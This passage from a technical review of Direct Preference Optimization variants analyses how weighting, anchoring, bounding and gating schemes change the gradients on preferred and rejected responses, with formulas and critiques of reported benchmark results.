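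$$\beta\left[q\,\sigma(-m) - (1-q)\,\sigma(m)\right]\left(a_A g_A - a_B g_B\right)$$

The first bracket is zero exactly where DPO stops, so unequal weights don't have to bias the result, but weights that depend on the label can. For a pair that always has the same label, DPO has no finite stopping point for the weights to move, so they affect only the path training takes.

### Weights based on gradients or on parts of responses

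The analysis of parameter gradients points to a different choice. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each response's gradient by its own length before subtracting, so that the ratio of the weights is $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$. If $\rho$ is the cosine between the gradients, the changes are

$$\Delta\log P_w \approx \kappa\,\|g_w\|\,(1-\rho), \qquad \Delta\log P_l \approx -\kappa\,\|g_l\|\,(1-\rho)$$

A cosine never exceeds 1, so the preferred response never falls and the rejected one never rises. Both conditions for moving the two responses in opposite directions therefore hold. In the earlier example, with squared lengths of 1 and 4 and an inner product of 1.5, the preferred response gains 0.25κ and the rejected one loses 0.5κ, whereas under DPO both fell. A response's weight doesn't depend on whether it is labelled preferred or rejected, so the weights don't change DPO's stopping point.

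The guarantee covers one small gradient step on one pair, and other pairs in the batch or Adam's rescaling can undo it. It weakens when the two responses are nearly identical, since a cosine of 0.99 between their gradients leaves only a hundredth of the possible change. The method also takes more computation, because it needs two separate gradients for every pair, while a trainer normally computes one for the whole batch.

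Yuan and colleagues' second proposal, sparse preference optimization, is meant to reduce the overlap between the gradients. It learns a mask for each response, so that only tokens above a confidence threshold count towards the margin, and it penalizes long masks. If the two responses are "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", ideal masks would keep the first word of each and ignore the second.

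Learned masks could also hide the problem, because they are trained to lower the loss and can do so by leaving out tokens of the preferred response that have become less likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest both designs but report no results for either.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SGDPO*, obtain unequal weights from parts of the responses. Their "pilot" term draws random tokens from each response and computes the gains $\hat G_w$ and $\hat G_l$ on those tokens alone. It then compares each full response with the sampled part of the other:

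$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pilot}} = -\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(\beta(G_w - \hat G_l)\big) - \tfrac12\log\sigma\big(\beta(\hat G_w - G_l)\big)$$

The theorems treat the sampled gains as constants. The weight on the preferred response then depends on $G_w - \hat G_l$, and the weight on the rejected one on $\hat G_w - G_l$. If β is 0.1, the full gains are −5 for the preferred response and −25 for the rejected one, and each sampled gain is 60 per cent of the full gain, then the sigmoid weights are 0.27 and 0.10. The preferred response therefore gets 2.7 times as much weight.

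By Theorem 3, SGDPO favours the preferred response when the tokens left out of the two samples have lost probability overall, and the rejected response when they have gained it. SGDPO therefore favours the preferred response mainly when both responses are becoming less likely.

Zhu and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback and scored them on MT-Bench:

| Model | Before | DPO | SGDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
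| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 7.97 | 7.82 | 8.14 |
| Llama-3.1 8B base | 7.03 | 6.85 | 7.44 |
| Qwen-2 7B Instruct | 7.78 | 8.21 | 8.36 |
| Qwen-2 7B base | 7.37 | 7.43 | 7.67 |

SGDPO beat DPO every time, but DPO made both Llama models worse, so part of the lead may reflect a poor baseline. Zhu and colleagues also chose the sampling fractions based on their scores. On the Llama base model, SGDPO still beat DPO by 3 per cent when the samples were as long as the shorter response, a setting that has the same gradient direction as DPO if the two responses are equally long. That is about a third of the largest reported gain, 9.19 per cent, in the setting where the method should have the least effect.

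*BPO* (2025) gives all the weight to one response in each pair. It replaces the margin with the smaller of two numbers, the preferred response's reward and the negative of the rejected response's reward, so only the response with the smaller number contributes to the gradient. If both responses have become less likely, the whole update goes to the preferred one.

### A method that often favours the rejected side

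Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, use the word "imbalance" for something else: a difference in how well the model understands the two responses. Their method has the confusingly similar name B-DPO. They measure the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt, and subtract its average uncertainty with the prompt. They call the result mutual information, $I$, and take a high value as a sign of good comprehension. The weights are

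$$\lambda_w = \frac{2I_l^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha}+I_l^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2I_w^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha}+I_l^{\alpha}}$$

The better-understood response gets less weight, in order to prevent overfitting to it. The weights add up to 2, so equal comprehension gives ordinary DPO with β unchanged, which avoids the confound in Balanced-DPO. A separate scaling factor, behind a stop-gradient, restores DPO's usual pair weight. The complete update is then

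$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(\lambda_w g_w - \lambda_l g_l)$$

The weights come from the reference model before training and do not depend on which response was preferred, so B-DPO has the same stopping point as DPO in the two-response example.

On unsafe prompts, the models tended to have higher mutual information with the preferred, safe answers. B-DPO therefore tends to give the rejected answer more weight on these prompts, while AdaDPO and Flex-DPO are designed to do the opposite. With $I_w = 1.2$, $I_l = 0.8$ and α = 1.5, the weights are 0.70 for the preferred answer and 1.30 for the rejected one. On safe prompts, the mutual information pattern was reversed.

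To test whether the difference in comprehension hurts training, Zhao and colleagues divided 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF at the median difference and ran DPO on each half. After training on the more balanced half, Mistral-7B scored 1.28 points higher on StrongReject, a test of harmful requests, and 4 points higher on XSTest, another safety test. Pairs with a small difference may also be better in other ways, so the split doesn't isolate the cause.

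They then trained three models on all the pairs. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on StrongReject:

| Model | Before | DPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 80.5 | 84.0 | 92.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.1 | 70.3 | 73.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67.5 | 78.9 | 85.6 |

General abilities changed little. Qwen2, for example, solved 72.7 per cent of the GSM8K mathematics problems after B-DPO and 72.3 per cent after DPO. But the safety tests used only harmful requests, including the unsafe half of XSTest, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The tests left out XSTest's harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which would have shown whether the models refused too much.

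An ablation on Qwen2 separates the two parts of the method:

| Version | StrongReject | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| With the unequal weights only | 85.3% | 82.5% |
| With the scaling factor only | 86.6% | 83.0% |
| With both | 92.0% | 84.5% |

The unequal weights alone added 1.3 points on StrongReject. The scaling factor alone added 2.6, although without the weights it can only change how much each pair counts, not how the pair's gradient is divided between the two responses. Most of the gain appeared when both were used together. The paper's explanation, that the factor prevents unstable gradients, was not tested separately.

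B-DPO's results fit poorly with the view that DPO neglects the preferred response. If safety improves when a method often shifts weight towards the rejected response on unsafe prompts, then giving the preferred response more weight can't be a general remedy.

### Does fuller balancing help more?

The full results for AdaDPO's cap are the most direct test of whether a fuller correction works better. Chen and colleagues varied the cap at β = 0.01 and kept the better of two learning rates:

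| Cap on the ratio | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 43.7% | 37.3% |
| 2 | 44.2% | 42.7% |
| 2.5 | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 41.6% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 39.8% | 37.1% |
| 5 | 38.4% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 34.8% |

The paper describes performance as robust between 1.5 and 2.5, but the length-controlled win rate drops by 3.7 points between 2 and 2.5, about twice AdaDPO's best-case lead over DPO. The raw win rate is more than 5 points lower on either side of 2.

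The other methods also work best at a middle setting. For SGDPO, sampling fewer rejected tokens should strengthen the push on the preferred response. With the preferred fraction at 0.9, the MT-Bench score was 7.48 when the rejected fraction was 0.6, but 7.11 when it was 0.5. B-DPO did best at α = 1.5 and worse at 2 and 2.5. In B-DPO, however, a higher α exaggerates differences in comprehension and is unrelated to $P_l/P_w$.

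A best value in the middle is common for any setting that researchers tune, so these curves don't prove that balance is harmful. How far the useful weights are from balance is more informative. Consider two responses of 200 tokens whose log-probabilities have gone from −200 to −205 and from −210 to −235:

| Rule | Weight on the preferred side relative to the rejected side |
|---|---|
| DPO | 1 |
| AdaDPO, per token | 1.11 |
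| Balanced-DPO | 1.15 |
| Flex-DPO, best setting for poems | 1.25 |
| Naive Balanced DPO | 1.3 |
| SGDPO, samples with 60% of each gain | 2.7 |
| Exact balance relative to the reference model | 485 million |
| Exact balance in probability | 10 trillion |

With weights like those in the last two rows, the DPO part of the update is negligible, and the method becomes supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response. When the rejected response is much more likely than the preferred one, exact balance in probability leaves little except the push against the rejected response.

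Weights between 1 and 3 are about the size needed to offset the imbalance in the parameter gradients. In the earlier example with responses of 100 and 200 tokens, $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$ was 1.96. Modest weights may therefore help by compensating for a larger $g_l$, or just by adding supervised learning. One could test this by training with weights based on measured gradient norms and comparing the results with those from a constant weight of the same average size.

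## What happens when the push is limited or the preferred response is anchored?

A trainer can change the shape of the loss instead of giving the preferred response a modest extra weight. Some methods anchor the preferred response by also pushing its probability up. Others limit the push against the rejected response once it has become unlikely. Both usually stop the preferred response from losing probability, but the model doesn't always get better. Anchoring greatly improved accuracy on school mathematics in one set of experiments and lowered chat scores in another. The evidence for limiting the push is mostly probability measurements and small gains on benchmarks.

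### Adding a supervised loss

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added an NLL term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m) - \frac{\alpha}{L_w}\log P_w$$

Here $L_w$ is the length of the preferred response in tokens and α sets the strength of the new term. The weights on the two parameter gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$ become

$$d_w = \beta\,\sigma(-m) + \frac{\alpha}{L_w}, \qquad d_l = \beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

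As the margin grows, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ shrinks towards zero while the NLL weight stays the same, so the NLL term eventually dominates. *Rethinking DPO* puts this point at the very start of training: with β = 0.1 and α = 1, the NLL part of $d_w$ is at least ten times the DPO part. But that calculation leaves out the division by length, which makes a large difference for a response of 200 tokens:

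| Margin | Ratio d_w/d_l without division by length | Ratio d_w/d_l with division by length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 85 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 557 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 4,045 | 21 |

In Pang and colleagues' version, the NLL part overtakes the DPO part only at a margin of 2.9.

The drawback of this delay is that the preferred response loses probability at first. In the earlier example, with squared gradient lengths of 1 and 4 and an inner product of 1.5, the preferred response rises and the rejected one falls only if the ratio is between 1.5 and 2.67. If those gradients stay fixed, the preferred response keeps losing probability until the margin reaches 2.2, where the divided NLL term brings the ratio up to 1.5. Above a margin of 3.5, the ratio exceeds 2.67 and both responses become more likely. At about 4.4 they rise equally fast, so the margin stops growing. Without the division, the ratio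 is never below 11, so the rejected response gains faster than the preferred one from the first step.

When Pang and colleagues trained on the preferred responses alone, the rejected responses also became more likely, almost as fast as the preferred ones. When they combined DPO with the NLL term, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

Their experiments used Llama-2-70B-Chat. For each problem, the model wrote 20 or 30 solutions, and the researchers paired those with correct final answers against those with wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved after one round of training:

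| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Supervised, on preferred responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with NLL term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Repeating the procedure with fresh samples raised the scores to 81.6, 86.7 and 20.8 per cent. The NLL term helped on all three tests, beating the best alternative by 7.9 points on GSM8K but by only about 1 point on the other two. Running supervised training first did not provide the same benefit as the NLL term.

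A fall in the preferred responses' probability can't explain every failure of plain DPO here. On GSM8K, their log-probability fell, and fell more after supervised training. On MATH, it rose slightly, but DPO didn't change accuracy. Pang and colleagues limit their conclusion to pairs that come mostly from the model itself, and leave open whether the NLL term is needed for responses from other sources.

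### Acting only below the reference level

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in *Smaug*, leaves the preferred response alone until it becomes less likely than under the reference model. In terms of the gains $G_w$ and $G_l$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[G_w - G_l - \mu\max(0,\,-G_w)\big]\Big)$$

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. If $G_w$ is positive, the maximum is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. If $G_w$ is negative, the bracket becomes $(1+\mu)G_w - G_l$, so the preferred response gets $1+\mu$ times the weight of the rejected one. With the usual μ of 5, the ratio jumps from 1 to 6 as soon as the preferred response drops below its reference level.

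The penalty also raises the pair weight. With β = 0.1 and gains of −5 for the preferred response and −25 for the rejected one, the margin is 2 under DPO but −0.5 under DPO-Positive, so the pair weight rises from 0.12 to 0.62. This makes the push on the preferred response 31 times as strong as under DPO and the push against the rejected response five times as strong.

In the example with fixed gradients, DPO lowers the preferred response's probability while it is above its reference level, and the penalty raises it when it falls below. Training therefore holds it close to that level while the rejected response's probability keeps falling. *Rethinking DPO* reports this pattern in a small network with four prompts and four possible responses per prompt. Under DPO-Positive, the preferred responses' probabilities hardly changed, and some responses that appeared in no pair became more likely. With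 the NLL term, the preferred responses became more likely.

The penalty changes the path of training, but the optimum remains as underdetermined as DPO's.

### Bounding the influence of the rejected response

Bounded-DPO, the method that *Rethinking DPO* proposes, replaces the rejected response's probability in the margin with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities:

$$P_{\text{mix}} = \lambda P_l + (1-\lambda)P_l^{\text{ref}}, \qquad m_B = \beta\left[\log\frac{P_w}{P_w^{\text{ref}}} - \log\frac{P_{\text{mix}}}{P_l^{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

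The parameter λ ranges from 0, where the loss does not depend on the rejected response, to 1, where it is the DPO loss. The mixture cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)P_l^{\text{ref}}$, so lowering $P_l$ can add at most $\beta\log\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$ to the margin. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, this limit is about 0.07. To reach a margin of 2, the preferred response must then gain more than 19 units of log-probability, however far the rejected response's probability falls.

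The derivative with respect to $P_l$ now has an upper bound:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P_l} = \beta\,\sigma(-m_B)\,\frac{\lambda}{P_{\text{mix}}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta\lambda}{(1-\lambda)\,P_l^{\text{ref}}}$$

The Bounded-DPO paper presents this bound as the reason Bounded-DPO is stable and DPO isn't. But for a response with a reference probability of $10^{-60}$, the bound is $10^{59}$. DPO's unbounded factor $1/P_l$ also cancels in the gradient with respect to the parameters, so removing it can't be what stabilises training.

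The derivative with respect to $\log P_l$ shows more clearly what the method does. It equals the ordinary coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(-m_B)$ times

$$q = \frac{\lambda P_l}{P_{\text{mix}}}$$

At λ = 0.5, this factor changes quickly:

| Change in log P_l since the start | Factor q | Weight on preferred relative to rejected |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 21 |
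| −5 | 0.007 | 149 |

For a 200-token response, a fall of 5 units is only about 0.025 per token. Bounded-DPO therefore almost stops pushing against a rejected response soon after training begins, unless other pairs make that response more likely again. After that, training is close to supervised learning on the preferred response, with a weight that shrinks as the preferred response becomes more likely.

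### The guaranteed floor

Bounded-DPO comes with a theorem about the preferred response. Suppose that training starts from the reference model and that every step lowers the loss. The initial margin is 0, so the margin can never be negative afterwards, and

$$\frac{P_w}{P_w^{\text{ref}}} \;\ge\; \frac{P_{\text{mix}}}{P_l^{\text{ref}}} \;\ge\; 1-\lambda$$

With λ = 0.5, the preferred response always keeps at least half of its reference probability. The same argument applied to DPO gives $P_w/P_w^{\text{ref}} \ge P_l/P_l^{\text{ref}}$, which sets no positive lower bound on $P_w$ because the right side can go to zero.

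A second theorem shows that Bounded-DPO's loss is lowest when $P_w = 1$ and $P_l = 0$. Every policy that minimises this loss also minimises DPO's, but the reverse is not true.

Both theorems assume that the dataset contains only one pair. With more pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one of them rises. For two pairs at β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a steadily falling average still allows one preferred response to become about 120,000 times less likely. Training on small batches also breaks the other assumption, because a step that lowers the loss on one batch can raise it on the whole dataset.

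### Four losses compared

To see how the losses behave in a language model, *Rethinking DPO* trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1 per cent of UltraFeedback, about 640 pairs, for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The learning rate was 50 to 100 times that of the paper's main experiments, so this was a stress test rather than ordinary training. All runs used β = 0.1.

| Loss | Preferred responses | Rejected responses | KL divergence from the reference |
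|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fell | Fell further | 372 |
| DPO with NLL term | Rose towards certainty | Fell | 347 |
| DPO-Positive | Rose slightly | Fell | 240 |
| Bounded-DPO | Rose slightly | Fell | 177 |

Bounded-DPO stayed closest to the reference model, but its divergence of 177 is still large. On average, the trained model's own responses are 177 log units more likely under the trained model than under the reference model. The NLL term kept the probability of preferred responses from falling but let the model drift nearly as far as DPO did. When asked to solve $X^2 + 3 = 12$, both the DPO model and the one with the NLL term produced endless strings of equations or fractions. The DPO-Positive model gave a fluent wrong answer, and the Bounded-DPO model found 3 and −3 after a muddled derivation.

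The main experiments used the full datasets and at most three epochs. The researchers trained on UltraFeedback for IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems, for GSM8K:

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 23.0 | – | – |
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with NLL term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
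| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| MinorDPO | 26.1 | – | – |
| SPPO | 26.6 | – | – |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO came first each time, by small margins. IFEval has 541 prompts, so chance alone gives a score a standard error of nearly 2 points, about the size of Bounded-DPO's lead over DPO. The researchers ran each configuration once and reported each method's best combination of learning rate and number of epochs. They also tried other values of λ, all of which beat DPO, and 0.5 was best overall.

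MinorDPO, from *Minor DPO Reject Penalty to Increase Training Robustness* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also reduces the penalty on rejected responses. It scored 0.8 points higher than DPO on IFEval, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The NLL term scored slightly below DPO on GSM8K here, whereas Pang and colleagues found an 11-point gain over DPO on the same test. The model here was far smaller and had already gone through supervised training on the preferred responses. The pairs also came from a ready-made dataset instead of the model's own attempts, a case that Pang and colleagues left open.

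### Gates on unlikely responses

Gradient-Gated DPO, by Mouiche and Bahi, leaves DPO almost unchanged until a rejected response has become unlikely in absolute terms. It multiplies the rejected response's gain by a gate $g$ between 0 and 1:

$$m_g = \beta\,(G_w - g\,G_l), \qquad g = \sigma\big(k\,(s - \tau)\big)$$

A stop-gradient keeps the model from learning to change the gate. The score $s$ summarizes the probabilities of the rejected response's tokens. The sequence version uses their geometric mean, and the token version uses their tenth percentile, which detects a few very unlikely tokens that an average would hide. The threshold τ sets where the gate is half closed, and $k$ sets how sharply it closes.

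With the sequence version's default settings, τ = 0.10 and $k$ = 50, the gate is 0.99 for a response with a typical token probability of 0.2 and 0.08 for one with 0.05. The gate never closes completely, because $s$ can't be negative. Its minimum is 0.007 in the sequence version and 0.44 in the token version, whose default threshold is only 0.005.

The gate makes the ratio of the two weights, $d_w/d_l$, equal to $1/g$. In the example with squared lengths of 1 and 4, the preferred response's probability rises once the gate is below 0.67. If the gate drops below 0.375, the rejected response's probability rises as well. The token version's gate can't go that low, so its weight ratio stays between 1 and 2.3, about the range in which modest fixed weights worked best.

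The gate also slows the growth of the margin, so the pair weight falls more slowly. On HH-RLHF, the average weight for Pythia-410M fell by 25 per cent over the first 4,500 examples with the gate, compared with 43.5 per cent under DPO.

Mouiche and Bahi measured how far the log-probabilities moved on held-out prompts with the same model and dataset. The last column covers unrelated and scrambled text:

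| Method | Growth of the gap | Preferred responses | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO, sequence version | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gated DPO, token version | 8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

With the gate, the likelihood of the preferred responses rose slightly instead of falling sharply, and it rose in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. But Cal-DPO, which pulls both implicit rewards towards fixed targets, did nearly as well without a gate, and IPO also removed most of the fall. All of these methods limit how far the gap between preferred and rejected responses grows. Mouiche and Bahi compare them after equal amounts of training, so it isn't clear how well plain DPO would do if training stopped when the gap reached 8.5.

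The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a separate test that compared thresholds, with the same model and training budget, the preferred responses fell by only 4.8 under DPO and rose by 3.5 with the default sequence gate.

Evidence that the gate improves answers is thin. On 30 prompts, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judged which of two answers was closer in meaning to a reference answer. The gated model won between 52.0 and 68.7 per cent of verdicts in all 32 comparisons, although two runs of 30 verdicts cannot produce either figure. The comparisons share prompts and models, so they are not independent, and many answers from both sides got stuck repeating themselves. For a prompt about the view from a beach, the judge preferred DPO's answer, which repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times.

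### Cooling easy negatives in image captioning

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* applies nearly the same gate to vision-language models. Its "cooling weight" multiplies the rejected gain by

$$w_c = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar\ell_l - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar\ell_l$ is the rejected response's average log-probability per token and $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ marks the level below which a negative counts as easy. Before this stage, the model goes through a modified form of supervised training. That stage adds a penalty when the average log-probability of bad responses is above a set limit. The paper describes the penalty as keeping bad responses from becoming too unlikely, but the formula does the reverse: it pushes them down until they reach the limit and then stops.

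The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and averaged the results of five runs. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, it scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, compared with 136.9 for DPO and 136.5 for supervised training. On MMMU, a test of multimodal reasoning, it scored 74.6 per cent and DPO scored 71.1. The cooled model's output also changed less from its starting point. It gave its top token a probability of 50 to 60 per cent, while DPO often gave more than 80, which is consistent with a weaker squeezing effect.

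The abstract credits these gains mainly to the cooling weight, but the ablations point elsewhere:

| Version | CIDEr on COCO | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 142.6 | 74.6% |
| Fixed weight instead of the cooling weight | 141.5 | 73.6% |
| No preference stage | 140.7 | 72.9% |
| No modified supervised stage | 137.6 | 71.8% |
| Easiest negatives left in | 137.4 | 73.4% |

Making the weight adaptive added 1.1 points of CIDEr, while the modified supervised stage added 5.0. The last row supports the idea that very easy negatives are harmful, but removing them from the data helped far more than adjusting their weight. There may also have been few easy negatives for the cooling weight to reduce, because GPT-4o wrote the rejected captions as slightly altered copies of the preferred ones, which makes them hard negatives.

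### Keeping the pair's total probability steady

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, penalise a change in the two responses' combined probability, whichever direction it takes. To keep long responses from overwhelming the calculation, they use the geometric mean of each response's token probabilities, $\bar P = P^{1/L}$:

$$\mathcal{R} = \nu\left(\log\frac{\bar P_w + \bar P_l}{\bar P_w^{\text{ref}} + \bar P_l^{\text{ref}}}\right)^2$$

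They add this penalty to a version of DPO that divides log-probabilities by length, and call the result N-DPO. If the sum has fallen, the penalty pushes both responses up, which helps the preferred response and weakens the push against the rejected one. If the sum has risen, the penalty pushes both down.

The penalty keeps the sum of the two responses' per-token average probabilities steady, but their combined probability can still change. For example, if the averages for two 200-token responses go from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is zero even though the pair's combined probability has grown by a factor of about $3 \times 10^{15}$.

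Im and colleagues also found that a small share of tokens accounts for much of the lost probability. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities moved by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response typically lost about 10. In Mistral-7B, 4.9 per cent of tokens account for about two thirds of the net fall in log-probability, and in OLMo-7B 1.8 per cent of tokens do. Many of these outliers are line breaks, full stops, commas and words such as "the". A preferred response can therefore become much less likely because the model has changed its formatting or phrasing, which may be why DPO often improves a model's answers while preferred responses lose probability.

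The gradient of the log-probability is largest for unlikely tokens, so when the summed log-probability has fallen, the penalty should mostly restore the outliers. It did so for Llama, but for Mistral the outliers got worse. Their average loss grew from 4.1 to 6.0, and the largest from 23 to 40. For OLMo the largest loss halved, but the average token lost more than under DPO. The selected N-DPO runs used about three times the learning rate of the DPO runs, which may have masked some of the penalty's effect.

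The same study tested the two anchoring methods on chat. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, after one pass through UltraFeedback:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| DPO with supervised term | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |

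Both anchoring methods did worse than plain DPO on every model, and DPO-Positive never improved on the starting model. The 4.1 per cent for Llama is doubtful, since two tables in the paper give different win rates for that method on the older AlpacaEval 1 (76.4 and 93.5 per cent). The other results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that anchoring generally fixes DPO. DPO-Positive did protect other abilities. On seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, it raised each model's average score by about 1 point, whereas DPO lowered it by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

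N-DPO beat DPO on all three models. The relative gain for Llama is 15 per cent, not the "over 20%" the paper states. The penalty itself seems to contribute little. In a separate comparison with length-normalised DPO, it added 1.9 points for Mistral, 0.9 for Llama and 0.7 for OLMo.

### What each remedy changes and costs

The remedies differ enormously in strength. Take again the two 200-token responses whose log-probabilities have gone from −200 to −205 and from −210 to −235. The second column gives the weight on the preferred response relative to the rejected one, at the settings described above:

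| Remedy | Ratio for this pair | Added settings | Main drawback in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL term, divided by length | 1.4 | Strength α | Lower chat scores |
| DPO-Positive | 6 | Penalty μ | Little or no gain in chat |
| Bounded-DPO | 70 billion | Mixture λ | Almost no push against the rejected response |
| Gated DPO, sequence version | 1.0 | Threshold τ, sharpness k | Smaller margin |
| N-DPO, with β = 1 and ν = 0.1 | 1.03 | Penalty ν | Mixed effect on outlier tokens |

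The gate does not act on this pair because the rejected response's tokens still have a typical probability of 0.31, well above the threshold. It would act on text to which the model assigns a low probability, such as many off-policy responses, even if training had barely changed that probability. Bounded-DPO instead acts based on how far a response's probability has fallen from its reference level, regardless of how likely the response was to begin with. The cooling weight works like the gate and adds two settings of its own, plus those of the extra training stage.

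None of these losses takes much longer to compute than DPO. Training Qwen2.5-0.5B on UltraFeedback took 6 hours and 10 minutes with DPO, DPO-Positive or Bounded-DPO, and two minutes more with the NLL term. The gate adds less than 5 per cent to the training time. Tuning takes more work, because a badly chosen setting can undo the benefit. When Mouiche and Bahi used a threshold of 0.03 after extended supervised training, the sequence gate hardly closed for Pythia-410M, and the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 5.4.

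## Is the push against rejected responses harmful or useful?

The push against rejected responses usually helps, but its value depends heavily on which responses the trainer rejects. In 2026 code experiments that kept the DPO loss and the preferred answers the same, some models got better or worse depending on where the rejected programs came from. Training suppressed meaningless text most strongly, without visible harm.

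### The early case for pushing responses down

In 2024, while reports of falling likelihoods were accumulating, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, argued that pushing responses down was an advantage. They called any term that lowers the likelihood of certain responses a "negative gradient", and sorted training methods by whether they have one and whether they draw new responses from the model during training:

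| Method | Samples during training | Pushes responses down |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, REINFORCE | Yes | Yes |
| DPO, IPO | No | Yes |
| Online reward-weighted regression | Yes | No |
| Supervised training on preferred responses | No | No |

REINFORCE is a simple reinforcement-learning method, and reward-weighted regression is supervised training that gives better responses more weight. DPO is not the only method that pushes against some responses. PPO and REINFORCE also make a response less likely when its reward is below average.

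One test used an artificial task with a known reward, where each response was ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. Among the methods that learned from a fixed dataset, those with a negative gradient learned faster. Tajwar and colleagues explain that a supervised loss trains the model to spread probability over every good response in the data, while a negative gradient lets it quickly concentrate probability on a few of them. They expect this difference to matter most when the starting model rarely produces the best responses. If it already produces them often, supervised training can be enough.

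Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect later showed the drawback of this concentration, since the responses that gain needn't be good ones.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues offered another early defence in *From r to Q*, where they attributed the falling implicit rewards to the choice of reference model. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, those responses resemble samples from the reference model. The average gain of such samples is

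$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. Some decline is therefore normal whenever the model learns anything after that kind of fine-tuning.

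But the identity applies only to an average over the reference model's own output. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected responses a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The log-probabilities change by +0.47 and −0.92, so the average change is −0.22 even though the preferred response has become more likely. The identity also doesn't limit how far the probability of preferred responses can fall or show which responses become more likely. Later work on parameter gradients addressed both questions, and the loss of refusals after safety training showed that the fall can be harmful.

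### When should the preferred response become more likely?

The reward equation behind DPO also says when a response ought to gain probability: only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the normalising constant. This threshold depends on how good the reference model's other responses are. Take β = 1 and three possible responses:

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Probability under the best policy |
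|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 3 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Middling | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

If the trainer samples the middling and the bad response, the middling one is preferred, but its probability should still halve. Raising it would make the model worse. However, this pair doesn't include the excellent response, so the DPO loss alone doesn't ensure that the lost probability goes to it.

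The best response, however, never loses probability under the ideal policy, because the threshold can never exceed the highest available reward. If every correct proof has a reward of 1 and every wrong one a reward of 0, all correct proofs should gain probability by the same factor, whatever their wording. A fall in their total probability is then a failure of training, but a fall in the probability of one particular wording matters less if other correct proofs gain at least as much as it loses.

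Anchoring the preferred response worked for Pang and colleagues but not in Im and colleagues' chat tests. This may be partly because Pang and colleagues' preferred solutions had correct final answers, whereas a preferred chat answer was only the better of two. The small model in *Rethinking DPO* is an exception to this pattern, because it gained nothing from an NLL term on GSM8K.

### Removing half of the update

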